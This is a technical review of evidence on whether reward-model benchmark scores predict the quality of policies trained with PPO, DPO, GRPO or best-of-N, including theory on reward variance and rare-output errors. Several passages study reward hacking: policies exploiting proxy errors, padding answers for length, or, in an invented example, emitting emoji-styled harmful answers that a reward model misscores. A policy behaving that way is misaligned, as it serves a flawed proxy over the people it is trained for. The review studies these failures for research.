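The nine reward models in the first row differ by nearly 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained against them with PPO differ by only 1.2 points. The best of these policies came from a reward model that scored 55.5, the second-lowest of the nine. The correlation between benchmark score and result, calculated from the printed scores, is 0.71 for best-of-N (interval about 0.1 to 0.9) and −0.26 for PPO (about −0.8 to 0.5). Both figures are rough because there are so few reward models, but the levelling-off after PPO is plain from the scores.

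This may come partly from how the researchers graded PPO. For each reward model, they report the best intermediate version of the policy across several settings, so a reward model that first improves a policy and later ruins it is graded on the policy at its best. This is reasonable if developers also stop at the best point, but they need a separate test to find it.

Benchmark accuracy should predict the result of best-of-N better than the result of PPO. Like a benchmark, best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, and it selects from answers that the starting policy already gives. PPO also depends on the gaps between scores, and it moves the policy towards new kinds of answer.

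If distance from the starting policy is part of the problem, a KL penalty should make the results of PPO more predictable. Wen and colleagues found that it partly does. Raising the penalty from 0 to 0.05 increased the Spearman correlation from 0.48 to 0.67, and at 0.10 it was 0.63, so accuracy predicted the overall order of the policies better with a penalty. But the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 to 0.40 and then 0.38, which means accuracy became worse at identifying the best policy.

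### One extreme reward model can decide the correlation

Across all 17 reward models in the PPO experiment, RewardBench 2 score has a correlation of 0.72 with the PPO result. Excluding the worst of the deliberately bad models lowers the correlation to 0.21. As with the agreement among benchmarks, a broken reward model accounts for most of the correlation, and it is harder to tell whether accuracy can rank good models.

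Frick and colleagues used human votes to test whether benchmark accuracy predicts the result of optimization. They chose nine popular reward models that scored well on RewardBench and used each one to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes a fixed set of answer pairs and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. To build the pairs, they had the starting model write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The reward model's top-scoring answer to a prompt became the preferred one, and an answer from a randomly chosen position in its ranking became the dispreferred one.

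The researchers then put the nine trained policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, together with three unmodified Llama models, and collected 12,190 votes. The best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, scored 1216 and the worst scored 1172. On the usual Elo scale, that 44-point lead means winning about 56% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the order of neighbouring policies is uncertain. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained model's 1178, though within the margin of error.

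Frick and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and these results. With nine reward models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, so the true correlation could be weak or nearly perfect.

The interval also doesn't account for the number of correlations they had to choose from. They compared five metrics on five tests of correctness and seven metrics on seven categories of human votes, which makes 74 correlations before any averaging. If 74 unrelated metrics had no connection with the results, at least one would reach 0.77 by luck about 40% of the time. The actual metrics overlap a great deal, which lowers that risk, and accuracy on human votes is a reasonable choice of metric. Still, a figure picked as the best of many will usually shrink when someone repeats the experiment. The same applies to their finding that the correlation rises to 0.80 when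 each reward model's grade depends mainly on its weakest categories.

Calculated from the printed scores, the correlation between average accuracy on the PPE correctness pairs and the Arena scores is 0.60. It again depends heavily on one reward model, falling to 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B, which ranks first on both measures.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results, which suggests that RewardBench could no longer rank the leading reward models of 2024. The researchers chose all nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, and the small differences between those scores may reflect how far each developer had tuned a model to the benchmark. The correlation therefore doesn't mean that developers should prefer reward models with low scores.

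A single reward model can also make accuracy look worse than it is. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, studied generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgement before choosing an answer. Two of them had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Accuracy of Qwen3-14B | Accuracy of RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench 2 (as pairs) | 87.9% | 88.5% |
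| PPE votes | 65.2% | 65.1% |

The researchers trained the same Qwen3-8B policy twice, once with Qwen3-14B as the reward model and once with RRM-32B. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, code, instruction following and general conversation, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

Across seven reward models, including these two, accuracy on the three benchmarks correlated with the final results at 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22, and Lai and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a weak predictor. Most of the apparent weakness comes from one failed run, with RRM-32B. Across the other six models, whose final scores they print, the correlations are 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65. The failed run still matters, because a collapse is what developers most want to avoid and none of the three accuracy scores predicted it.

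### When the benchmark doesn't match the training

The three reward models with the highest RewardBench 2 scores in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment produced some of the worst policies. One of them, which scored 72.6 on the benchmark, was the best of all 17 reward models for best-of-N, but the policy trained against it with PPO reached only 54.5, barely above its starting score. The three reward models were trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model. The researchers attribute the poor results to this difference in lineage, although Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu model share a Llama base model and differ only in later training.

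Two other reward models had a matching lineage but were trained on Skywork preference data, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO runs. They also did about one to four points worse than the nine well-matched models. The gap between matched and mismatched reward models remained when the researchers lowered the KL penalty. Scores on RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE did not predict this gap either.

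Only five of the 17 reward models were mismatched, and all 17 used the policy's own tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because mixing tokenizers is hard to implement. The effect could be larger or smaller in other setups. If it holds up, a developer shouldn't simply download the reward model that leads a benchmark. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the top reward model's recipe to one's own model and prompts.

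Although mismatch matters a lot, Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing reward models on answers from the policy that will be trained. When they replaced the original RewardBench answers with answers from the Llama 3 policy, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N.

The quality of the answers mattered more than their origin. The researchers sorted many answers to each prompt by gold reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy on pairs of middling and poor answers best predicted best-of-N results, while accuracy on pairs of very good and middling answers best predicted PPO results. This is probably because PPO pushes the policy further. Most of its later answers are good by the starting policy's standards, so a reward model that can only tell mediocre answers from bad ones is of little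 use.

The choice of test prompts also affects how well accuracy predicts results. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o replace a growing share of the test prompts, either with rewordings or with new prompts of the same type. As the share of reworded prompts grew, the correlation with PPO results fell steadily, while the correlation with best-of-N results was less sensitive. For best-of-N, accuracy was also more predictive when measured on the same subject as the results. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with results on mathematics prompts, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other subjects. This advantage disappeared with PPO, where mathematics results correlated less with accuracy on mathematics prompts (0.15) than with accuracy on safety prompts (0.31). The researchers suspect that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO training.

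The 77% from the PPE experiment describes a favourable case, because the benchmark, the training and the final grading were unusually similar. The human-vote half of the benchmark, most of the training prompts and the final grades all came from Chatbot Arena. DPO also uses only the order of a reward model's scores, and the reward model never scores answers from the changed policy. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may make different demands on a reward model.

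*RewardMATH* is a mathematics benchmark that compares one correct solution with many incorrect ones. Its project page, *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, reports that RewardMATH scores correlate strongly with the results of optimized policies, while RewardBench scores correlate only weakly. The page also stresses that correct and incorrect solutions should be similar apart from their correctness. In RewardBench, the correct and incorrect mathematics solutions also differ in style.

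### Evidence that moderate accuracy is better

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, make a stronger claim than the other studies: that the most accurate reward models train worse policies than moderately accurate ones. Their task was to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They trained separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and saved versions at many points during training, which gave them a range of accuracies:

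| Quality | Accuracy of the reward models used in training | Accuracy of the reward model used as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49 to 69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64 to 77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44 to 70% | 70.9% |

They then used PPO to train T5 language models of three sizes, stopping a run when its KL divergence passed a threshold. They graded the policies with a separate reward model for each quality. For every quality and model size, the policy with the highest grade had been trained with a reward model of moderate accuracy.

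The last column of the table is a serious problem for this result. The judges were hardly more accurate than the best reward models under test, and they made mistakes on 22 to 30% of their own test examples. A policy could get the highest grade because its reward model happened to share the judge's errors. The result is also based on only the single best policy, and such a series has many moderately accurate reward models but only one that is most accurate. If there were ten reward models and accuracy made no difference, the best policy would come from a model other than the most accurate one 90% of the time.

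Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models overfit, learning details of their training data that don't carry over to new text. But they measured accuracy on held-out examples, where overfitting would normally lower the score. Overfitting could still do harm on the policy's own answers, which may differ from anything in the dataset. They also suggest that moderately accurate reward models give more suitable rewards, but the pattern of rewards changes from task to task. In the runs they plot, the most successful reward model gave higher and more variable rewards for relevance, higher and steadier ones for factuality, and lower and more variable ones for completeness.

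The paper gives stronger evidence that the most accurate reward model doesn't always produce the best policy than that moderate accuracy is preferable. Work with larger models also supports the first claim. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of several sizes. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores were generally better, but a higher score didn't always lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a test of chatbot answers. The policy trained with the smallest reward model (7 billion parameters) tended to raise its scores by writing longer answers. With the largest (72 billion), answer length stayed much more stable, and the policy did best on ArenaHard after correction for style.

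Better training data for the reward model can help. *CleanRM* (2026) trained reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, using several methods to correct for wrong labels. After GRPO, every method led to safer policies than training on the uncorrected labels did. On the safety test HarmBench, for example, two existing methods raised the score of a Qwen3-8B policy from 0.665 to 0.705 and 0.727.

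### Rival metrics

Collecting more answers per prompt makes accuracy a slightly better predictor of the result of optimization. With five answers instead of two, Wen and colleagues raised the Spearman correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Replacing accuracy with a measure of agreement between whole rankings raised these to 0.68 and 0.69. For a fixed total number of answers, using more answers per prompt usually helped more than using more prompts. But ranking five answers takes more comparisons than ranking two, and when they held the number of comparisons fixed, the extra answers gave no significant advantage for PPO.

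*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark that involves no ranking. Just before a reward model scores an answer, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers. MRMBench tests how much information about the answer this list contains. For each of six qualities (harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), the researchers freeze the reward model and train a simple classifier to predict human labels from the list. The reward model's grade is the classifier's accuracy on new answers.

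To compare this grade with ranking accuracy, they trained ten reward models from two Llama models, using between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs, and ran PPO with each. An automatic judge compared the resulting policies with the starting policy. The table sets their correlations beside those of Lai and colleagues, who propose a metric of their own:

| Metric | Study | Reward models | Correlation with results | Rough 95% interval |
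|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy | Huo and colleagues | 10 | 0.34 | −0.37 to 0.80 |
| RM-Bench accuracy | Huo and colleagues | 10 | 0.78 | 0.30 to 0.95 |
| MRMBench | Huo and colleagues | 10 | 0.89 | 0.59 to 0.97 |
| HelpSteer3 accuracy | Lai and colleagues | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| HelpSteer3 fidelity score | Lai and colleagues | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |

The intervals for MRMBench and RM-Bench overlap almost completely, so there is little evidence that probing predicts PPO results better than a good ranking benchmark. Huo and colleagues' ten reward models also differed mainly in the amount of training data, so any metric that rises with more data would do well in this comparison, and the amount of data itself might too. A harder test would use reward models from different developers.

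A probe can also detect information that the reward model doesn't use. For example, it may detect from the list of numbers that an answer is harmful, even if harmfulness doesn't affect the final score. MRMBench is therefore better suited to finding out what information a reward model could use when scoring than to predicting which answers it will reward.

The fidelity score of Lai and colleagues counts a verdict as correct only if the reason is right too. In their example, a reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but gives the reply's bullet points as the reason. A policy trained with that reward model could learn to write bullet points instead of being kind. To compute the score, Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference explanation for each label and checks whether the reward model's explanation is based on the same point. On HelpSteer3, 59% of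 RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed this check, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's, so the score separated the two reward models when accuracy could not.

Fidelity's lead over accuracy shrinks without RRM-32B. For the six other reward models, the correlation on HelpSteer3 is 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. The researchers also trained two of those six to match reference explanations, and those two produced the best policy at each model size. This is encouraging for the training method but leaves few independent cases for judging the metric. The method also needs a written explanation, which an ordinary reward model doesn't give because it returns only a number.

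Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, also find that existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of optimized policies. They use the degree of overoptimization to study how to design better benchmarks, but warn against making it "the end goal". A reward model can avoid overoptimization and still provide very little training signal, for instance by giving nearly every answer the same score.

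## Why an accurate reward model can still train a policy badly

Noisy labels, small samples and mismatched prompts explain part of the weak link between benchmark accuracy and training results, but two other problems would remain even if these were fixed. A reward model can rank every answer correctly but give them such similar scores that the policy learns very slowly. It can also rank nearly every answer in a test correctly but make its few mistakes on answers that training pushes the policy toward, which can make the policy worse.

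### Reward variance

Razin and colleagues measure separation by reward variance. For a prompt x and a given policy, it is

Var(x) = the average of ( r_P(x, y) − V_P )² over the policy's outputs y.

This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two outputs drawn independently. Take again the four answers with scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and suppose the policy writes each a quarter of the time. A second reward model squeezes the scores towards their average by a factor of ten:

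| Reward model | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.475 | 0.0369 |
| Squeezed | 0.4475 | 0.4675 | 0.4875 | 0.4975 | 0.475 | 0.0004 |

Both models rank the answers identically, so they get the same result on any test of ranking accuracy. But each score in the second row is only a tenth as far from the average, so a policy gradient update is a tenth as large.

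The variance also depends on the policy. If a policy writes answers 3 and 4 each 49% of the time and the other two each 1% of the time, the variance under the original scores drops from 0.037 to 0.005, because the policy rarely writes the answers that the reward model separates most clearly.

### The minimum training time

Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance makes training slow however accurate the reward model is. Let V be the reward variance for the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Raising the policy's average reward on a prompt by γ takes at least

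C / V^(1/3), with C = min( 1 − e^(−γ/9), 1 − e^(−7/(3β)) ) / (8 L² J²).

Here β is the coefficient of the KL penalty, L is the maximum length of an output in tokens, and J is the largest sensitivity of the network's next-token scores to its parameters during training. Without a KL penalty, the second term in the minimum is 1. Dividing V by 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. The result holds for any reward, so it limits the growth of the ground-truth reward as well as the proxy reward.

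The proof first shows that the gradient, which sets the size of each update, is small. It divides the outputs into those whose scores lie within a distance c of the average and those further away. By Chebyshev's inequality, the policy produces the distant outputs with a total probability of at most V/c², so their contribution to the gradient is at most proportional to V/c². The nearby outputs are common, but their contribution is at most proportional to c. Setting c to the cube root of V makes both limits proportional to V^(1/3).

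The gradient starts small, and the researchers show that it can't grow quickly because the higher derivatives are small too. The policy's parameters therefore stay close to their starting values for a long time. During that time the policy writes almost the same answers, so its average reward hardly changes under any reward function.

The theorem doesn't predict actual training times. With outputs of up to 512 tokens, 8L² is about 2 million, so the minimum is extremely low. High variance also doesn't guarantee fast training. And the proof assumes exact gradients and tiny steps, while real training estimates each gradient from a few samples.

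### Perfect accuracy and slow training

For a simpler kind of policy, in which each output has its own adjustable parameter, Razin and colleagues construct a perfectly accurate reward model that trains the policy more slowly than an almost entirely inaccurate one does. The accurate model ranks every output correctly but gives them all scores between 0 and 1/T, so the minimum training time is proportional to T, which can be arbitrarily large.

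The inaccurate model gives one very good output a score of 1 and all the others scores near zero, in reverse order of quality. If there are 100 possible outputs and the favoured one is the best, the model correctly ranks only the 99 pairs containing that output, out of 4,950, for an accuracy of 2%. Yet the policy improves quickly, in a time at most proportional to 1 divided by the starting probability of the favoured output.

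Multiplying the accurate model's scores by T might solve the problem, but stretching scores to a standard range does not always help. The construction also works if the reward model gives an extreme score to an output that the policy almost never writes and gives the likely outputs similar scores. The scores then already span a wide range, so stretching them changes little.

At almost every level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer inaccurate ones. The 2% model works only because its designers knew which output to favour.

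A further theorem shows that the best reward model can depend on the policy. Suppose outputs a and b are both excellent. Reward model A gives a score of 1 to output a and −1 to everything else, and reward model B does the same for output b. If a policy produces output a 20% of the time and output b once in a million answers, its reward variance is 0.64 under A and 0.000004 under B. A is then much better for this policy, but B would be much better for a policy with these frequencies swapped. A benchmark that gives each reward model one score for all policies cannot rank A higher for the first policy and B higher for the second.

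### The experiment with Pythia

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with ArmoRM as the gold reward model. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with answers from various language models. The researchers used 33,135 prompts to train reward models and 8,284 to train the policy with RLOO.

They trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM. The starting policy wrote the answers for 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0% of the prompts, depending on the reward model, and the answers for the rest came from UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the policy-training prompts, which left every ranking correct. They also trained a policy on the unaltered ArmoRM scores.

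| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% policy answers | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% policy answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% policy answers | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% policy answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
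| ArmoRM (ground truth) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. The paper's rank correlations fit only one order of the six reward models after the first epoch, when the policy had seen about half the prompts. The 50% model came first, followed by the 75%, 100% and 25% models, all of which misranked more than a third of the policy's own answers. The squeezed model, which made no ranking mistakes, came fifth, and the 0% model came last.

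Across the six reward models, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the gain in ground-truth reward. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. That makes sense, because variance affects how fast the proxy reward rises and accuracy affects how much of that rise also appears in the ground-truth reward.

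With only six reward models, the correlation of 0.83 has an approximate 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.98. Variance and accuracy on the policy's answers put the five trained models in the same order, so both have a rank correlation of 0.6 with the gain, and the ranks can't show which of the two matters. The evidence that variance matters separately from accuracy therefore comes mainly from the squeezed model, an artificial case in which half the prompts give the policy almost nothing to learn from. The researchers did find similar trends when they changed the share of squeezed prompts and the squeezing factor.

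The correlation for variance was much lower in four further versions of the experiment, all with the smaller Pythia-1B as the policy:

| Version | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Variance and accuracy averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, main experiment | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
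| Pythia-1B, different gold model | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, scores scaled differently | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

In the third version, the trained reward models had almost the same variance (0.69 to 0.76), so variance could explain little. The averaged measure did well in the other four versions, so a developer who can estimate both properties should probably consider both.

### When a proxy beats the ground truth

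In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the ground-truth reward faster than training on the ground truth. One explanation, based on the theory, is that all five trained proxies had a higher reward variance than ArmoRM.

This comparison depends on how the researchers standardized the scores. For each reward model, they collected scores for 5,000 answers to 500 prompts, subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation. The total variance is then 1, so the reward variance in the table is roughly the share that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. For ArmoRM this share is 26%. The other 74% comes from differences between prompts, which don't help the policy because RLOO compares answers to the same prompt.

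Rescaling a reward model's scores also changes their variance. In the last version in the table above, Razin and colleagues divided each model's scores by their typical spread within a prompt, which gives every reward model the same average variance during training. The original variance figures then had a correlation of 0.28 with the gain in ground-truth reward, compared with 0.41 under the usual scaling. With only six reward models, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

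The proxies' lead was temporary because, with longer training, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner under them and could fall as the policy exploited their errors. Accurate reward models also typically reached a given ground-truth reward with less change to the policy. For example, a policy trained with the perfectly accurate model had a much lower KL divergence from its starting point at the same ground-truth reward.

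### Different policies and public reward models

To test whether the best reward model depends on the policy, Razin and colleagues trained six small policies with each of four public reward models. The first row of the table gives each reward model's RewardBench score, and the other rows give the increase in ground-truth reward for each starting policy:

| Reward model | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
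|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench score | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model varied by policy, but the one with the highest RewardBench score was best for four of the six. Choosing it for the other two would have given up 13 to 16% of the best available gain. The loss was larger when the researchers trained Pythia-1B with GRPO instead of RLOO. There, the top-scoring reward model produced a gain of 0.067, compared with 0.131 for GRM-Gemma-2-2B.

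High reward variance isn't enough on its own. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all six policies, and training against it raised its own scores the most. But it was also the least accurate on the policies' answers, and it produced the smallest ground-truth gain for four of the six policies.

### Rescaling flat rewards

Standard GRPO divides each score's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. If a reward model squeezes all its scores on a prompt by a factor of 1,000, this division cancels the squeezing. The squeezed ArmoRM should therefore train about as well as the original under GRPO. Razin and colleagues tested it with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

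A learned reward model is harder to repair because small differences between its scores may be mostly noise. Dividing by a small number enlarges that noise too. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things equal, the minimum error in GRPO's gradient estimate for a prompt is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that, with a Bradley-Terry style reward, GRPO produced better and more varied answers without dividing by the standard deviation of rewards. It also reports that the division made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. Another option, described in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), is to draw prompts in proportion to the estimated spread of their rewards, so training rarely uses prompts that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

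*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the scores to increase their variance. For each group of answers, its algorithm finds the scores with the highest variance that keep the same average, stay within the allowed range and never reverse a ranking. The new scores have at most three distinct values. If the allowed range is 0 to 1 and the four answers are equally likely, scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 become 0, 0, 0.9 and 1, and the variance rises from 0.037 to 0.227.

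In their experiments with a Pythia policy and two public reward models, the adjusted scores led to a higher ground-truth reward than ordinary GRPO after the same number of steps. This result doesn't directly support the theory, because GRPO also divides the adjusted scores by their standard deviation, which cancels the increase in variance. Only the change in the pattern of the scores remains. After the division, the original scores become −1.43, −0.39, 0.65 and 1.17, and the adjusted ones become −1.00, −1.00, 0.89 and 1.10. The improvement may therefore come from a sharper split between good and bad answers. The adjustment also creates ties, here between the two worst answers, which could lower the reward model's measured ranking accuracy.

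### Mistakes on rare outputs

Even a reward model with plenty of variance can train a policy badly if it is wrong about outputs that are rare in the data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when a low average error on the data guarantees a good policy. They measure a policy by its regret, which is its shortfall from the best possible policy as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to a regret below a chosen limit L.

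They give the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can take many forms, and some will be very rare in the data, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space. With invented numbers, the rewards for one dangerous request might be:

| Answer | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 60% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Harmful answer in ordinary text | 39.99% | −1.0 | −1.0 |
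| Harmful answer with cat emojis | 0.01% | −1.0 | 1.0 |

The average error is only 0.0002. If the pairs follow these shares, the reward model misranks one in 4,000 pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer, so a benchmark with 450 such pairs would most likely contain none that it misranks. But the policy that maximizes the learned reward always gives the harmful answer with emojis, and its regret is 1, the highest possible.

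A small enough error does guarantee low regret if the data contains every possible output. For a single prompt, with the error measured as a share of the reward's range, Fluri and colleagues prove that it is sufficient to have

ε < (the share of the rarest output) × L / √2.

If the rarest output makes up one millionth of the data and the limit on regret is 0.1, the average error must be below 0.00000007. In general, this condition can't be relaxed by more than a factor of √2.

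Collecting more answers with emojis would fix this example but not the general problem. If there are at least 1/ε harmful styles with no outputs in common, at least one makes up at most a fraction ε of the data. With ε at 1%, a hundred such styles are enough to make every possible data distribution unsafe.

A KL penalty gives only limited protection. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the policy in the example starts with the same shares as the data and β is 0.05, the answer with emojis gets a probability of about 1%. If its learned reward were 1.5 instead of 1.0, that probability would be above 99%, but the average error would rise only from 0.0002 to 0.00025 and the ranking accuracy wouldn't change. Fluri and colleagues prove a general version of this result for RLHF. For any distribution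 of prompts, the guarantee fails if every prompt has a bad answer that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to write.

### Why this is a worst case

A single bad reward model within the error limit makes a data distribution unsafe, even if training is very unlikely to produce that model. For example, a neural network that has learned to penalise harmful answers in many languages and formats may also penalise harmful answers with emojis. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and they do not say how many real failures their mechanism explains.

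The analysis also assumes that training finds the best policy for the learned reward. But a policy gradient method learns from the answers the policy generates, and a policy that uses the emoji style once in 10,000 answers will seldom receive the mistaken reward. Shang and colleagues prove that, within a fixed training time, errors on sufficiently improbable outputs have almost no effect, even with exact gradients. This is consistent with the earlier analysis, which describes the end point of unlimited optimization. The danger therefore grows with the length of training and with anything that makes the rare outputs more common during it.

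Fluri and colleagues also derive a set of linear inequalities that gives an exact test of whether a data distribution is safe when there is no KL penalty. But the coefficients depend on the true reward function, which is unknown outside small artificial problems.

### Why perfect accuracy is enough for best-of-N

Flat rewards don't affect best-of-N sampling. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Such a reward model ranks any N outputs in the same order as the ground truth, so the output with the highest proxy reward also has the highest ground-truth reward. The squeezed version of ArmoRM would select the same outputs as the original.

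The proof requires the reward model to correctly rank every pair of outputs the language model could produce, and a benchmark score of 100% doesn't establish that. The proof also doesn't imply that the more accurate of two imperfect reward models is better. A reward model that often misranks answers of nearly equal quality can select better answers than one that makes a single disastrous mistake.

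Best-of-N is also vulnerable to mistakes on rare outputs, and the risk grows with N. Suppose a language model writes the three kinds of answer in the emoji example in the same proportions as the data. The reward model selects the harmful answer with emojis whenever one appears among the N draws. This happens for 0.16% of prompts with 16 draws, 12% with 1,280 and more than 99% with 60,000.

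## Harmful, benign and beneficial reward errors

Flat scores and mistakes on rare outputs are faults of a whole reward function. Shang and colleagues study errors on single outputs, and prove that giving one output the wrong score can make the ground-truth reward rise more slowly, at the same speed, or faster. The effect depends mainly on how common the output is at the start of training and on how its score compares with the policy's average.

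### How fast each output gains

The theory covers a simplified form of training. There is one prompt, with a finite list of possible outputs. Each output y has a fixed list of numbers, its feature vector φ(y), and the policy has a list of adjustable parameters θ of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the output's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

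π(y) = e^(logit of y) / (the sum of e^(logit) over all outputs).

Training follows the exact gradient of the average proxy reward V_P in infinitely small steps, with no sampling noise and no KL penalty. "Time" here corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

Suppose first that the feature vectors are orthonormal, which means that each has length 1 and any two are at right angles. The policy can then change one logit without touching the others. Raising the logit of y slightly makes y more likely and takes probability from every output in proportion to what it already has. Per unit of logit, the average reward gains π(y) × r_P(y) and loses π(y) × V_P. The gradient moves each logit at exactly this rate:

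growth of the logit of y = π(y) × ( r_P(y) − V_P ).

Researchers call the difference in brackets the advantage. An output's logit grows quickly only if the output is both common and better than average. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) already gave a version of the rule for tasks with many successive decisions.

### A mediocre output in the way

Imagine a mathematics question with three possible outputs: a complete proof, a proof with a gap in it, and a wrong answer. Their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, and the policy starts by writing the wrong answer 70% of the time. Training on the true rewards begins like this:

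| Output | Starting probability | Reward | Advantage | Growth of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.458 | 0.0146 |
| Mediocre | 0.29 | 0.8 | 1.258 | 0.365 |
| Bad | 0.70 | −1.0 | −0.542 | −0.379 |

The average reward is −0.458. The best output has the larger advantage, but the mediocre one is 29 times as common, so its logit grows about 25 times as fast.

Now let the proxy reward make a mistake and score the mediocre output −1, the same as the bad one. The average drops to −0.98:

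| Output | Proxy reward | Advantage | Growth of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 1.98 | 0.0198 |
| Mediocre | −1.0 | −0.02 | −0.0058 |
| Bad | −1.0 | −0.02 | −0.0140 |

Only the best output's logit grows. (The mediocre output still gains a little probability at first, because the bad output's logit falls faster.)

In a numerical solution of the equations, a policy trained on the true rewards soon writes the mediocre output almost all the time, and its probability of writing the best one falls from 1% to about 0.04%. It takes more than 10,000 units of time before it writes the best output 90% of the time, compared with about 40 with the mistaken proxy.

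Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, explain where the pull comes from. The mediocre output has a positive advantage only because worse outputs drag the average down. Once the policy has concentrated on the mediocre output, the best output gains ground on it only if

π(best) / π(bad) ≥ ( r(mediocre) − r(bad) ) / ( 2 × ( r(best) − r(mediocre) ) ).

In the example, the right-hand side is 1.8/0.4 = 4.5. The bad output must first become several times rarer than the best one, and it disappears more and more slowly because its logit also moves in proportion to its probability. In Mei and Osband's own simulation, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%, ordinary policy gradient needed over 7,000 iterations to escape.

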